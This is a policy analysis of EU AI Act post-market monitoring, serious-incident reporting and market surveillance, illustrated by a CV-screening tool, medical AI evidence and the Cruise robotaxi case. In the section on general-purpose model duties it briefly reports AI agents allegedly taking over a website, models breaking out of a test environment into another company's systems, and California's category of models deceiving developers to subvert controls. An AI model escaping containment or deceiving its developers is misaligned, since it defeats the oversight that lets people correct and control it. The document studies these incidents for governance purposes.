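How much use a provider has to observe depends on how rare the fault is. Suppose a system has run *n* times without causing harm. If the true chance of harm per use is *p*, the chance of seeing no harm at all is (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. The highest rate that would still produce such a clean record 5% of the time is therefore the solution of

(1 − *p*)*ⁿ* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*.

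Under the statistical rule of three, if a system causes no harm in n uses, the upper 95% confidence limit on its rate of harm is about 3/n. After 3,000 uses without harm, the provider therefore still can't rule out a rate of about 1 in 1,000. At that rate, a system that handles 300,000 cases a month would harm 300 people a month. To lower the limit to 1 in 10,000, the provider needs 30,000 uses without harm.

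The rule also assumes that the provider learns of every harm. If only one in ten harms is reported, 3,000 uses without a report are still consistent with a harm rate as high as 1 in 100.

Bias in the CV tool would show up as a difference in rates. Say the tool used to put forward 20% of both men and women, and after an update it puts forward only 17% of women. The number of applicants needed in each group is roughly

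*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two selection rates. The figure 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. With rates of 20% and 17%, the answer is about 2,600 men and 2,600 women.

The company can collect that many in a day if its 300 employers each receive 1,000 applications a month, half of them from women. A single employer would need more than five months. Halving the gap to 1.5 points roughly quadruples the required sample, to about 10,800 per group. Individual employers can therefore catch gross failures, but only someone who pools their data can catch a moderate bias quickly.

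Comparing more groups also makes false alarms more likely. A provider that runs ten independent comparisons, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, has a 40% chance of at least one when nothing is wrong. It can reduce the chance for each comparison to 0.5%, but then it needs about 4,500 applicants per group instead of 2,600.

A difference in selection rates also does not prove that the tool is biased, since the men and women who apply may differ in their qualifications. A clearer test is to run the live tool on pairs of CVs that are identical except for a career gap, which the company can do at any time. Any difference in score within a pair comes from the gap. This works well for faults that someone has thought of, but comparing real selection rates can also reveal a problem whose cause nobody has guessed.

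### Faults that monitoring misses

Some faults do not show up in the data, however large the sample. For example, a hiring tool might screen 1,000 applicants, of whom 250 would do the job well. It puts forward 200, and the employer interviews them and finds 150 good candidates. The other 100 good candidates are among the 800 rejected applicants, whom nobody interviews. If an update then makes the tool replace 30 good candidates who have career gaps with 30 equally good ones who don't, the employer still finds 150 good candidates in 200 interviews, so its measure of success stays the same even though the tool has become unfair.

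Radiology has the same problem. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (2026) considers software that signs off normal scans without a radiologist. Once no human reads those scans, hospitals cannot audit the software by comparing its reports with a radiologist's. The article suggests that radiologists re-read a random selection of the scans that the software classified as normal. An employer could similarly interview a random tenth of the rejected applicants. In the example, those 80 interviews would find about ten good candidates, but few employers would pay for them unless the instructions for use specified them.

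Other outcomes become visible too late. An employer may need a year to judge a new recruit, and a missed tumour can take longer to show. If the provider retrains its model every month, the outcome then reflects a version a dozen updates old. The employer may also have deleted the logs by then, since the Act requires it to keep them for only six months.

Even when someone knows the outcome, it is often the deployer rather than the provider. Potočnik and Fujs distinguish two ways a model can go out of date. In data drift, the incoming cases change, for instance when a hospital starts to treat older patients. A provider that sees the inputs can detect this on its own. In concept drift, the relation between the inputs and the right answer changes. The provider needs fresh labels to detect this, meaning expert verdicts on what each scan showed, and Potočnik and Fujs note that deployers may have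 to supply them.

Privacy law limits what providers and deployers can share with each other. Article 4a, which the Omnibus added, lets them use sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, to detect and correct bias, but only if other data, including synthetic data, would not be adequate. They must delete the records once they have corrected the bias, and they may not let any other party see them. An employer that records applicants' ethnicity to check for bias therefore can't send the records to the provider, even if it has too few applicants to detect bias on its own. Deployers also have no duty to carry out such checks.

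The employer could probably send totals instead, such as "14 of 90 selected", if nobody could identify an individual from them. Sex is not sensitive data under EU data-protection law, so these limits would not stop the company from checking whether the tool disadvantages women.

Interactions between systems are even harder to monitor. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a Brussels think tank in a series that had support or input from members including Apple and Microsoft, describes a hospital that uses several AI systems from different vendors. One estimates each patient's risk before surgery. Another monitors patients on the ward afterwards and waits longer to sound an alarm for those the first system rated low-risk. The first vendor releases a planned update that makes its scores more accurate for elderly patients. The ward system now receives scores unlike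 those its maker tested it on, so it may perform worse even though nobody has changed it.

The first vendor's monitoring would record an improvement. The second vendor might see more missed alarms without knowing that the scores had changed. Article 72 requires both vendors to consider interactions with other AI systems "where relevant", but only the hospital can see how all the systems work together.

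### When an updated system is no longer the certified one

Certification covers a system as it was when it was assessed, but software often changes afterwards. According to *From model failure to system harm*, a 2026 review of evidence on healthcare AI, 44.9% of the radiology AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised had at least one software-version update. After enough updates, the system a provider sells may no longer be the one it certified.

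Under the AI Act, a system that has been substantially modified counts as a new system and needs a new conformity assessment. Article 3(23) defines a change as substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment and it either affects compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or alters the intended purpose that the provider assessed. The European Commission's *Recital 128* page gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples of changes that may affect compliance. CERRE also draws a rule of thumb from the Commission's guide to product law, under which a change is substantial if it requires new safeguards because it goes beyond what the first risk assessment covered, introduces a new danger or increases an existing one.

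One of CERRE's cases is a job-screening tool that an HR department regularly retrains on the latest twelve months of applications, with small shifts in performance across demographic groups. The table applies the definition to this case, assuming the company itself does the retraining, and to some related changes.

| Change to the CV tool | Is it a substantial modification? |
|---|---|
| Monthly retraining that the company planned at the start, with results inside the limits it documented | No |
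| The same retraining, but accuracy for women falls outside those limits | Probably, if the tool then no longer meets the requirements |
| An employer lowers the cut-off for the shortlist through a built-in setting | Unclear; probably not if the company assessed that range of settings |
| The company swaps the general-purpose model inside the tool for a newer one | Depends on whether the company planned for it and how far accuracy changes |
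| An employer starts to use the tool to choose staff for promotion | Probably, because the purpose has changed |

In the last case, the employer becomes the provider of the modified system and takes on all of a provider's duties. The same could happen to an employer that retrains the tool in a way the company did not plan for.

Whether monthly retraining requires a new assessment depends almost entirely on the limits that the company wrote down before release. CERRE points out that providers can choose strategically how broadly to draw the initial assessment. A company could plan to "retrain on new data as needed" and argue that it foresaw every later version. An authority would have good grounds to reject such a vague plan, because nobody can assess changes without knowing their size. But if the company certifies itself, an authority may never see the plan unless something else draws its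 attention to the tool.

Which version the company compares against matters as much as the limits. Suppose retraining lowers the selection rate for women by a quarter of a percentage point each month. To detect one such drop, from 20% to 19.75%, the company would need about 400,000 applicants per group, more than its 300 employers supply in two months. After a year the drops add up to three points, which it could detect with 2,600 applicants per group. A company that compares each version only with the previous one could therefore pass every monthly check and still end up with a discriminatory tool. It should compare each version with the certified one, ideally by keeping a copy and running both on the same CVs.

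*High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026), a philosophical account of identity, describes a hypothetical hospital triage system that sorts patients into high and low priority. During an outbreak, the provider retrains the system overnight for about a month and adds fairness rules and a new kind of explanation, while the hospital's engineers make their own changes. Accuracy stays stable and the provider insists that the system is the same, but clinicians find the new explanations useless and want a full reassessment.

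For Ferrario, a system remains the same if it keeps its function, the set of requirements that define how it should work (such as accuracy, fairness and explainability), and its overall level of performance against them. The triage system fails this test unless the provider had planned the changes in advance. The test usefully shows that stable accuracy is not enough to make a system the same. Taken literally, though, it would count almost every retrained model as a new system, so it needs to allow for small changes. It also combines all the requirements into one overall level, so better explanations could offset worse accuracy for older patients. Separate limits for each requirement would avoid that.

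Ferrario also asks when two copies in use at the same time count as the same system. The answer affects monitoring. If one employer shortlists the top 5% of applicants and another the top 40%, a clean record at the first is weak evidence of fairness at the second. The provider can pool their results only if it also records how each employer has configured the tool.

### How far makers of medical devices monitor

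Most of the evidence on whether companies do this work comes from medical devices. IGJ inspected 13 manufacturers in 2023 and 2024, mainly small and medium-sized firms that sold low-risk devices, software or older diagnostic tests. None met all the monitoring requirements. Just over half had a plan, and more than half lacked a clear procedure for seeking out information. Many confused monitoring with vigilance, the separate duty to deal quickly with individual incidents. The firms were weak at noticing problems, but whenever one concluded from its data that it had to change a design, a label or the instructions, it did so.

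Thirteen firms are a small sample, but the Swiss regulator, Swissmedic, found something similar. Potočnik and Fujs report that it inspected 27 makers of low-risk devices and that 19 (70%) could not produce adequate monitoring documents. They found no comparable evidence for makers of the highest-risk devices.

Most of the figures for AI devices come from American records. The review *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models* (2025) cites a finding by Dolin and colleagues that only about 9% of FDA-approved healthcare AI had a plan for surveillance after deployment. Some of the other makers may monitor their products without such a plan.

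*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) examined every AI device that the FDA cleared between September 1995 and July 2023. Only 5.2% had any reported adverse event after release, a lower rate than for non-AI devices cleared through the same procedure. This may be because AI devices are safer, but also because users fail to recognise a wrong output as a device fault. *From model failure to system harm* describes 266 adverse-event reports on machine-learning devices, of which 16% involved actual harm. According to the review, such reports give no reliable estimate of how often harm occurs. Applying the rule of three, which gives an upper bound on the rate of an event that has not been observed, would require knowing how many times doctors had used the devices.

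Hospitals, which deploy the AI, do somewhat better than the makers' plans suggest. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* (2026) cites a national sample of US hospitals in which 58.1% monitored AI after introducing it in 2024, though most of those had no continuous check for drift, and 47.4% did not evaluate accuracy after deployment. Such evaluations can reveal changes in performance. In an example from the review, a system that diagnosed COVID-19 had a roughly 70% chance over 19 weeks of ranking a random patient with the disease above one without it, but this varied between 66% and 74% across periods.

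Evidence from outside medicine is weaker. In *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026) used keywords to search 480 incidents from 2020 to 2026 in the public AI Incident Database for signs that companies had met their duties under the AI Act. They found no evidence of the monitoring Article 72 requires in 77.1% of incidents, and internal monitoring had detected only 24 (5%). The coding relied largely on public reports, which seldom describe a company's internal checks, and faults that a company catches and repairs quietly rarely reach the database. They also found far better compliance in the 24 incidents that companies detected themselves, but this is partly circular because they counted the method of detection as evidence of monitoring.

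The Dutch and Swiss results probably apply best to providers like the CV company, since many of the inspected firms also sold products without an outside assessment. IGJ noted that such firms often lack experience with monitoring. An online software provider can collect data more easily than a maker of crutches, because every use of its product can pass through its own servers, but it still needs a plan, thresholds and the missing outcomes. When the Dutch inspectors made follow-up visits, manufacturers showed that they could meet the requirements, so their earlier failures came mainly from giving the requirements too little attention and priority.

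## Serious incidents and the duty to report them

A provider that finds a fault through monitoring may prefer not to disclose it. The AI Act therefore requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities. The duty mostly begins once harm has occurred, so it leaves out many faults caught in time.

### What counts as a serious incident

Under Article 3(49), an incident or malfunction of an AI system is serious if it causes one of these outcomes, directly or indirectly:

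- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations under EU law that are intended to protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The Act does not define "incident" on its own. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) gives misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy and temporary downtime as examples of incidents or malfunctions. A system malfunctions if it does not perform as intended or falls short of the performance stated in its technical documentation. The provider must report such an event under Article 73 only if it leads to one of the four outcomes.

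Two related terms come from outside the Act. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, defines a hazard as an event that could lead to harm. A near miss is a hazard that almost led to harm but didn't, for instance because somebody stepped in. The table applies these terms to the earlier example of a system that ranks emergency calls.

| Event | Term | Reportable under Article 73? |
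|---|---|---|
| A test shows that the system ranks some heart attack symptoms too low | Hazard | No |
| The system ranks a real heart attack too low, but the dispatcher notices and sends an ambulance at once | Near miss | No |
| The system crashes for ten minutes and dispatchers rank the calls themselves, without delay | Malfunction | No |
| The system ranks a heart attack too low, the ambulance comes late and the patient suffers lasting heart damage | Serious incident | Yes |

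The provider may still have to contact the authority about the first three events. Under Article 20(2), a provider that learns that its system presents a risk must investigate the causes and inform the authority, even if nobody has been hurt. This duty applies only if the risk goes beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for the system's purpose, which the provider judges for itself. A test showing that the system misjudges a whole class of heart attacks should qualify, but one near miss might not.

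### Hard cases in the Commission's draft guidance

Article 73 gave the Commission until 2 August 2025 to issue guidance on reporting. It published a draft on 26 September 2025. By then, according to DLA Piper (2025), companies had widely criticised the vague terms in the definition. Latham & Watkins, in *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025), noted many placeholders in the text and expected a final version to apply from August 2026. The Commission's later Omnibus proposal still listed the guidance as in preparation, and the Commission does not appear to have published a final version since.

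The draft interprets indirect causation broadly. A malfunction counts as a cause if the harm would not, or probably would not, have occurred without it, even if a human made the final decision. If an AI system misreads a scan and the doctor relies on it and chooses the wrong treatment, the provider has to report the resulting harm. The provider also has to report it when a recruitment tool discards qualified candidates because of their gender and the employer considers only those who pass. The Commission excludes harm that results from unexpected errors by users. But a recruiter who accepts the tool's ranking without opening the CVs is behaving predictably, so the company in the running example could hardly rely on that exception.

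Another example in the draft is a credit-scoring system that wrongly marks someone as unreliable, leading a bank to refuse them a loan. This illustrates causation, but a refused loan is not in itself one of the four outcomes. The provider would have to report it only if the refusal also breached the applicant's fundamental rights, for example through discrimination, or caused serious harm of another listed kind.

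The test for causation works poorly for statistical harm. Suppose that 90% of heart attack patients die if the emergency-call system delays their ambulance, and 70% would die even if it came promptly. The share of deaths that the delay caused is then

(0.9 − 0.7) ÷ 0.9 ≈ 22%.

The fault kills 20 of every 100 patients it delays, but each patient who died would probably have died anyway, so no individual death meets the draft guidance's test. Article 73 sets a lower threshold, requiring a report once a causal link is reasonably likely or, if someone has died, as soon as the provider suspects one. A provider that sees the pattern should therefore report it, and the final guidance should confirm that a statistical link is enough.

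Article 3(49) uses the word "serious" in describing three of its four outcomes, but not breaches of fundamental rights. In the draft, the European Commission nevertheless interprets the provision as requiring reports only of breaches that interfere significantly with rights "on a large scale". It argues that authorities would otherwise receive many reports that call for no action.

The CV tool's bias against career gaps would probably qualify as a serious incident. The tool does not use applicants' sex, but the draft also counts discrimination through a proxy, such as a lending model that uses postcodes and so rejects applicants from mainly minority neighbourhoods. The scale is large because 300 employers use the tool. If the company had only one customer with 90 applicants, the answer would be less clear, because the draft sets no threshold. A court could also reject the large-scale condition,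 because the Act does not contain it.

The provider must also decide whether anyone has broken the law. A rule that disadvantages women can be lawful if it serves a legitimate aim by proportionate means. The provider could argue that preferring recent experience is such an aim, and that it will not know of a breach until a court finds one. That reading would greatly weaken the duty, because lawsuits take years. Requiring a report once a breach is reasonably likely would avoid this problem.

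The draft is also inconsistent about infrastructure. If the provider of an Annex III system is itself subject to equivalent reporting duties under another EU law, Article 73(9) requires it to report only breaches of fundamental rights. In one passage, the Commission infers that this limit applies to AI used in sectors such as water and electricity, because cybersecurity and resilience laws already cover those sectors. But those laws may bind the water company and not the software firm that supplies it. In another passage, the Commission says that if a customer has reported an irreversible disruption under the cybersecurity law, the supplier should treat it as a serious incident under the AI Act too. If suppliers follow the first passage, the AI authority may have to learn of such disruptions from other authorities.

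### Steps and deadlines

The EU AI Act's *Article 73* sets out the procedure, and the draft guidance adds some detail. For the CV tool, it would run as follows:

1. An employer that identifies a serious incident informs the company immediately, which the Commission takes to mean within 24 hours, and then the authority. If the company does not answer within 24 hours, the employer takes over its reporting duties.
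2. The company reports to the market surveillance authority of the country where the incident occurred, as soon as it has established that a causal link exists or is reasonably likely.
3. The company investigates without delay, assesses the risk, takes corrective action and cooperates with the authority.
4. The authority takes appropriate measures within seven days of receiving the report. National authorities must notify the Commission immediately, whether or not they have acted.

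The report must arrive no later than 15 days after the provider (or, in some cases, the deployer) learns of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death, and two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement". Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026) explains that providers report to the AI Office for the AI systems it supervises.

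A widespread infringement is, roughly, a breach of EU law that harms the shared interests of people in at least two member states other than the one where it began. If a German company's tool disadvantages women in France and Spain, the company may have only two days to report it, compared with ten for a death. The company must report immediately in both cases, and these are the maximum times allowed, but it is odd that discrimination has the shorter limit. The draft's examples of shared interests are the environment, public health and democratic institutions, so the Commission may have had other cases in mind.

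These deadlines start when the provider becomes aware of the incident. If the company notices in March that fewer women pass its screening and confirms in May that career gaps are the cause, the Act leaves room to argue about when the 15 days began. A company that never compares men's and women's results may never become aware. The reporting duty therefore gives providers a reason to look less closely. Only the separate duty to monitor and the risk that somebody else finds the fault can offset this.

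Providers may send an incomplete first report and complete it later. During the investigation, they must inform the authority before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The Act does not require permission, so the company can still repair a dangerous tool quickly. The European Commission lists overwriting training data, changing log files and disabling monitoring tools as alterations that could affect the evaluation. If the CV tool retrains itself every month, the company needs to save a copy of the faulty version that screened the applicants before the next update replaces it, or nobody will be able to run paired CVs through that version.

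Seven days is a short time for the authority as well. It may have only the incomplete first report, and the cause of a bias can take weeks to establish. The authority can prohibit sales or order a recall if the report already shows a serious risk, but in less clear cases it will probably start by demanding documents and logs.

### Duties for general-purpose models and frontier developers

Article 73 applies to high-risk systems only from December 2027, but developers of the most capable general-purpose models already have to report serious incidents. According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), only China and the EU had adopted such a duty for general-purpose AI as of July 2025. California followed with SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which applies from January 2027.

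| Law | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incident involving a high-risk system | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | National market surveillance authority, or the AI Office |
| AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice | Serious incident involving a general-purpose model with systemic risk | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities |
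| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, an appropriate authority |
| New York, RAISE | Critical safety incident, defined as in California | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services |

Model developers can voluntarily sign the Code of Practice to help show that they comply with the Act. Under its Commitment 9, signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. They then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that, to encourage reporting, the Commission has made clear that a report is not an admission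 of wrongdoing.

Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, set out the four kinds of event that count as a critical safety incident in California:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), or their theft or alteration, if it results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
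- a model's use of deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's controls, outside a test designed to elicit this, if it materially increases catastrophic risk

Only the last of these can happen without any harm. The theft of a model's weights is not reportable in California if it has not yet hurt anyone, but under the Code it counts as a serious cybersecurity breach and must be reported within five days. California does, however, expressly cover a model that deceives its developer, which is not among the harms listed in Article 3(49).

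The first European cases show how unclear the reporting threshold is. According to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026), OpenAI sent the Commission an incident report about AI agents that allegedly took control of a German website. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, points out that nobody died, no infrastructure failed and no published account described a breach of fundamental rights. The Code sets deadlines, but Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, found none for this kind of event.

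A Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* that OpenAI filed no formal report on another security incident, known as RubyGems. OpenAI did tell the AI Office about a third incident, in which its models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of the company Hugging Face. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, conclude that the Act required a report in that case but may not require one in future cases.

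Outsiders can't check how these companies applied the threshold. The Commission confirmed the report on the German website but did not say when the report had arrived or under which provision OpenAI had filed it. California's Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymised annual summaries, starting in 2027.

### How much goes unreported in other fields

Medicine has the longest record of incident reporting. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that compared the number of side effects reported to the authorities with an estimate of how many had occurred. In the median study, 94% went unreported. Among studies of specific serious reactions to specific drugs, the median was still 85%.

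Such figures do not mean that authorities miss 94% of dangerous drugs, since one drug can harm many people. If each harm has a 6% chance of reaching the authority, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of 50 harms does so is

1 − 0.94⁵⁰ ≈ 95%.

But on average about 17 people suffer harm before the first report arrives, and one report rarely proves anything. Assuming that each person reports independently is also unrealistic for the CV tool. Patients usually know that they are ill, but none of the rejected applicants can see that they lost the interview because of a career gap, so 18,000 harms could produce no reports.

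Under-reporting also distorts comparisons between products. If two products each have 50 reports, but users report 10% of the cases of harm from one and 2% from the other, the true totals are 500 and 2,500 cases.

Doctors, who often have no legal duty to report side effects, supplied many of the reports in these studies. Medical device manufacturers in the United States must report adverse events, normally within 30 days. In the BMJ study *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers to the US Food and Drug Administration*, Everhart and colleagues (2025) examined more than 4.4 million manufacturer reports on events between September 2019 and December 2022. Manufacturers sent 71% of the reports on time and 4.5% between 31 and 180 days after learning of the event. Another 9.1% took more than 180 days, and the rest lacked usable dates. Three manufacturers accounted for over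 half of the late reports, which suggests that a regulator could reduce late reporting considerably by pursuing a few companies. The study could not count events that manufacturers never reported.

For AI devices, the contents of the reports may be a bigger problem than their timing. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic et al., 2025) examined the US regulator's adverse-event records for about 950 devices authorised between 2010 and 2023. A few devices accounted for nearly all the reports, and many reports lacked basic information. The regulator designed its forms for events such as a broken part or an injured patient. The forms have no suitable place to report that a model has become less accurate because the patient population has changed, or that it gives different answers to nearly identical scans. Authorities that receive reports under the AI Act will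 need forms with fields for the software version, the affected groups and the change in error rates.

The crash-reporting rules for automated vehicles in the United States avoid some of these problems. Since 2021, an order from the road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has required companies to report certain crashes if an automated driving or advanced driver-assistance system was in use within 30 seconds of impact. Companies do not have to decide whether the system caused the crash. At first, they had one day to report the most serious crashes and ten days to update the report. An amendment in June 2025 extended the one-day limit to five days.

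A trigger of this kind is hard to dispute, and outsiders can check compliance against police records. Providers of emergency-call systems could similarly be required, for example, to report every patient who died after the system gave their call a low priority. Hiring has no obvious equivalent of a crash, but a gap between groups' selection rates that exceeds a fixed size might serve as a trigger.

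Even clear triggers do not produce comparable figures. In the first ten and a half months, companies reported 392 crashes involving driver-assistance systems, 273 of them involving Teslas. Tesla had many such cars on the road, and they transmit crash data to the company automatically, while some other carmakers learned of crashes only if a customer complained. The data also omitted distance driven, so nobody could calculate a crash rate. In August 2025, NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla because many of its reports had arrived months after the crashes. Tesla attributed the delay to a fault in its data collection.

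### The Cruise case

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi braked, ran her over and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the taxi tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres). She survived with severe injuries.

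By the next morning, more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging, according to a later investigation by Quinn Emanuel, a law firm hired by Cruise. Staff met several authorities that day and played a video of the crash. They did not mention the dragging and, as they put it, let the video speak for itself, but a poor internet connection interrupted it in some meetings. The written report that Cruise had to send NHTSA within a day and its ten-day update both described the collision but left out the dragging.

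California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which licensed the taxis, said it had learned of the dragging from another government agency. It suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because it found the company had misrepresented the safety of its technology. In 2024, Cruise agreed to pay $112,500 to California's utilities regulator and $1.5 million to NHTSA for its incomplete disclosures. That November, it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and accepted a $500,000 criminal fine. A month later, General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business.

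The AI Act allows incomplete first reports, but Cruise's was incomplete because the company left out something it knew. A provider that reports a drop in the selection rate for women is using the rule as intended if it writes that it has not found the cause, but it is doing what Cruise did if it has found the cause and leaves it out. To tell these cases apart, an authority needs to learn what the company knew on the day it reported, for instance from internal messages and test results. It should also ask specific questions in writing, because the Act's specific fine for misleading information applies to answers to a request.

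Cruise's account was easy to check because the crash happened on a public street, the emergency services attended, and a recording existed that regulators could demand. If the CV company left the career-gap bias out of a report, the authority might have no outside evidence to contradict it.

### What incident databases can show

Until official reports accumulate, researchers rely on public databases of AI incidents, which draw largely on press reports. Each database defines an incident differently. As Sidhu and colleagues explain, the AI Incident Database accepts alleged harms and near harms, while the OECD's monitor searches the news for events that fit its definition, which requires actual harm. Researchers also disagree on whether a failure that recurs at 300 customers counts as one incident or 300.

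Mumtaz and colleagues, whose results on monitoring appear above, also looked for evidence of reporting in the AI Incident Database. They started with 1,365 records and were left with 480 after excluding older cases, scams, deliberate misuse and others that did not fit. They found no evidence of a report for 82.9% of the incidents to which they considered Article 73 applicable.

The 82.9% figure is weak evidence of whether companies will obey Article 73, because the duty did not apply to any high-risk systems when these incidents happened, and many took place outside the EU. A keyword search of press articles would also miss confidential reports to regulators. The database also cannot show what share of faults companies detect themselves. In a study of cloud services for generative AI, cited by Sidhu and colleagues, people detected 38.3% of production incidents and automated monitors detected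 the rest. Many of these incidents were presumably technical failures, which are easier to detect automatically than unfair decisions.

Press-based databases show that particular kinds of failure happen, and they can preserve enough detail for others to learn from. They cannot give a rate of harm, because nobody records how often people use each system without trouble. A rise in the count may reflect more use of AI, more interest among journalists or more faults. These databases also overrepresent striking events compared with slow ones. Journalists are more likely to report a chatbot insulting a customer than a three-point fall in the selection rate for women, although the fall does more harm.

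### Whether companies should report near misses

Some researchers want companies to report all incidents and near misses, not just serious harm. Suppose dispatchers catch 49 of every 50 dangerous errors made by the emergency-call system, and the one they miss kills someone. An authority that received near-miss reports could notice the fault after five or ten of them, but under Article 73 it may have to wait for the first death, which would come after 49 near misses on average. Reports from many providers could also reveal a weakness that each has seen only once, and harms that seem minor individually but add up.

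The main objection to requiring near-miss reports is the burden. Companies would have to investigate events that hurt nobody, and authorities would have to read the results. The European Commission defends limiting the duty to serious incidents as a way to filter out reports that require no action. If, hypothetically, 1,000 providers each reported 20 near misses a year and an official spent two hours on each, the work would occupy about 25 full-time staff across the EU. That seems manageable overall, but a small country that hosts many providers would have a lot of work. Providers might also report every trivial error to protect themselves, or stop recording near misses so that they have nothing to report.

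Supporters can reply that near misses do not need the same reporting procedure as deaths. In American aviation, pilots and controllers send confidential reports to NASA, which removes their names, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations reported within ten days. AI providers could similarly send quarterly totals for a few defined events, such as how often dispatchers raised the priority of a call the system had ranked low. The software already records most of this, so reporting it would add little work. A provider would also find it harder to hide an unusual total than to argue that one event fell below the reporting threshold.

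Existing rules partly cover events that have not caused serious harm. Hennis found three places where developers who sign the Code of Practice must consider near misses, for example when they identify risks or reassess their safety framework, but Commitment 9 does not require them to report these events. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* rules have required manufacturers since 11 September 2026 to report security flaws that attackers are actively exploiting, whether or not serious harm has followed.

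The case for reporting near misses is strong for the emergency-call system, because its errors can kill people and dispatchers can recognise them. It is weaker for the CV tool, because an employer seldom learns that the tool was about to reject a good candidate. The authority would learn more about the CV tool from regular figures on selection rates than from any number of individual reports.

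## Market surveillance by authorities

A provider's report contains only what the provider has noticed and decided to disclose. If the CV company never compared men's and women's results, or compared them and did not report the difference, the authority has to learn of the career-gap bias some other way. EU law gives it many ways to do so, but authorities may not have the staff to use them.

### How the AI Office and national authorities divide the work

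Since the Omnibus, the AI Office has been the sole supervisor of AI systems developed by the same company or group as the general-purpose model they are built on. It is also the sole supervisor of AI in very large online platforms and search engines, which include Facebook, YouTube, LinkedIn and Google Search, according to PPC Land, a trade publication on online marketing.

In the European Union, national authorities remain responsible for four exceptions among systems built on a company's own model: AI in Annex I products, AI in critical infrastructure, AI for the administration of justice, and certain systems that police forces, border authorities and financial institutions provide. The exceptions do not cover AI in very large platforms.

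National authorities supervise everything else, and the European Commission's *Article 74* page shows that the sector often determines which authority is responsible. The table gives the usual supervisor, though countries may sometimes choose another.

| System | Supervisor |
|---|---|
| CV screener built on another company's model | The national authority that the country has chosen |
| CV screener sold by the developer of the underlying model | AI Office |
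| AI that ranks candidates inside LinkedIn | AI Office |
| AI in a medical device | The national authority for medical devices |
| A bank's credit-scoring system | The national financial supervisor |
| Emotion recognition for the police | The data-protection authority or an equally independent body |
| AI that an EU institution uses | European Data Protection Supervisor |

The AI Office's exclusive role covers deployers only if they belong to the same company or group as the provider. If a model developer sells a CV screener to 300 employers, the AI Office therefore supervises the developer, while national authorities supervise the employers, who know which applicants they interviewed. The AI Office and the national authorities need each other's help to examine the whole case.

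If the CV company builds its tool on somebody else's model, the national authority supervises the tool but may be unable to get information about the model. In that case, according to Article 75 as published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the authority can ask the AI Office, which must supply any information it considers relevant within 30 days.

If a national authority suspects a breach in a system that the AI Office supervises, it has to send the Office a reasoned request. The Office must reply without undue delay, and within four months at most, saying whether it will use its powers and, if not, why. The law sets no deadline for finishing the investigation. In the earlier example, the CV tool wrongly screened out 3,000 people a month, so up to 12,000 could be wrongly rejected before the national authority knew whether anyone would investigate. When a provider reports a serious incident,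 the AI Office has seven days to take appropriate measures. Some of the difference is reasonable because a suspicion needs more checking than a provider's own report, but four months is a long time to decide whether to investigate.

### Documents, data and inspections

An authority will normally begin with documents. Providers of high-risk systems must give it full access to their documentation and to their training, validation and testing data, through a remote connection if appropriate. With the CV tool, officials could count how often past employers had rejected applicants with career gaps, and check whether the company had ever tested for the resulting bias.

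Access to source code is more restricted. The authority can get the code only if it needs it to assess whether the system meets the high-risk requirements, and only after it has exhausted tests and audits based on the provider's data and documents, or found them insufficient. This protects trade secrets. It hinders the authority less than one might expect, because the code of a machine-learning system reveals little about how it scores people, which depends mostly on the weights. Article 74 does not mention weights, so an authority that wanted them would probably have to rely on its general power to demand data and embedded software.

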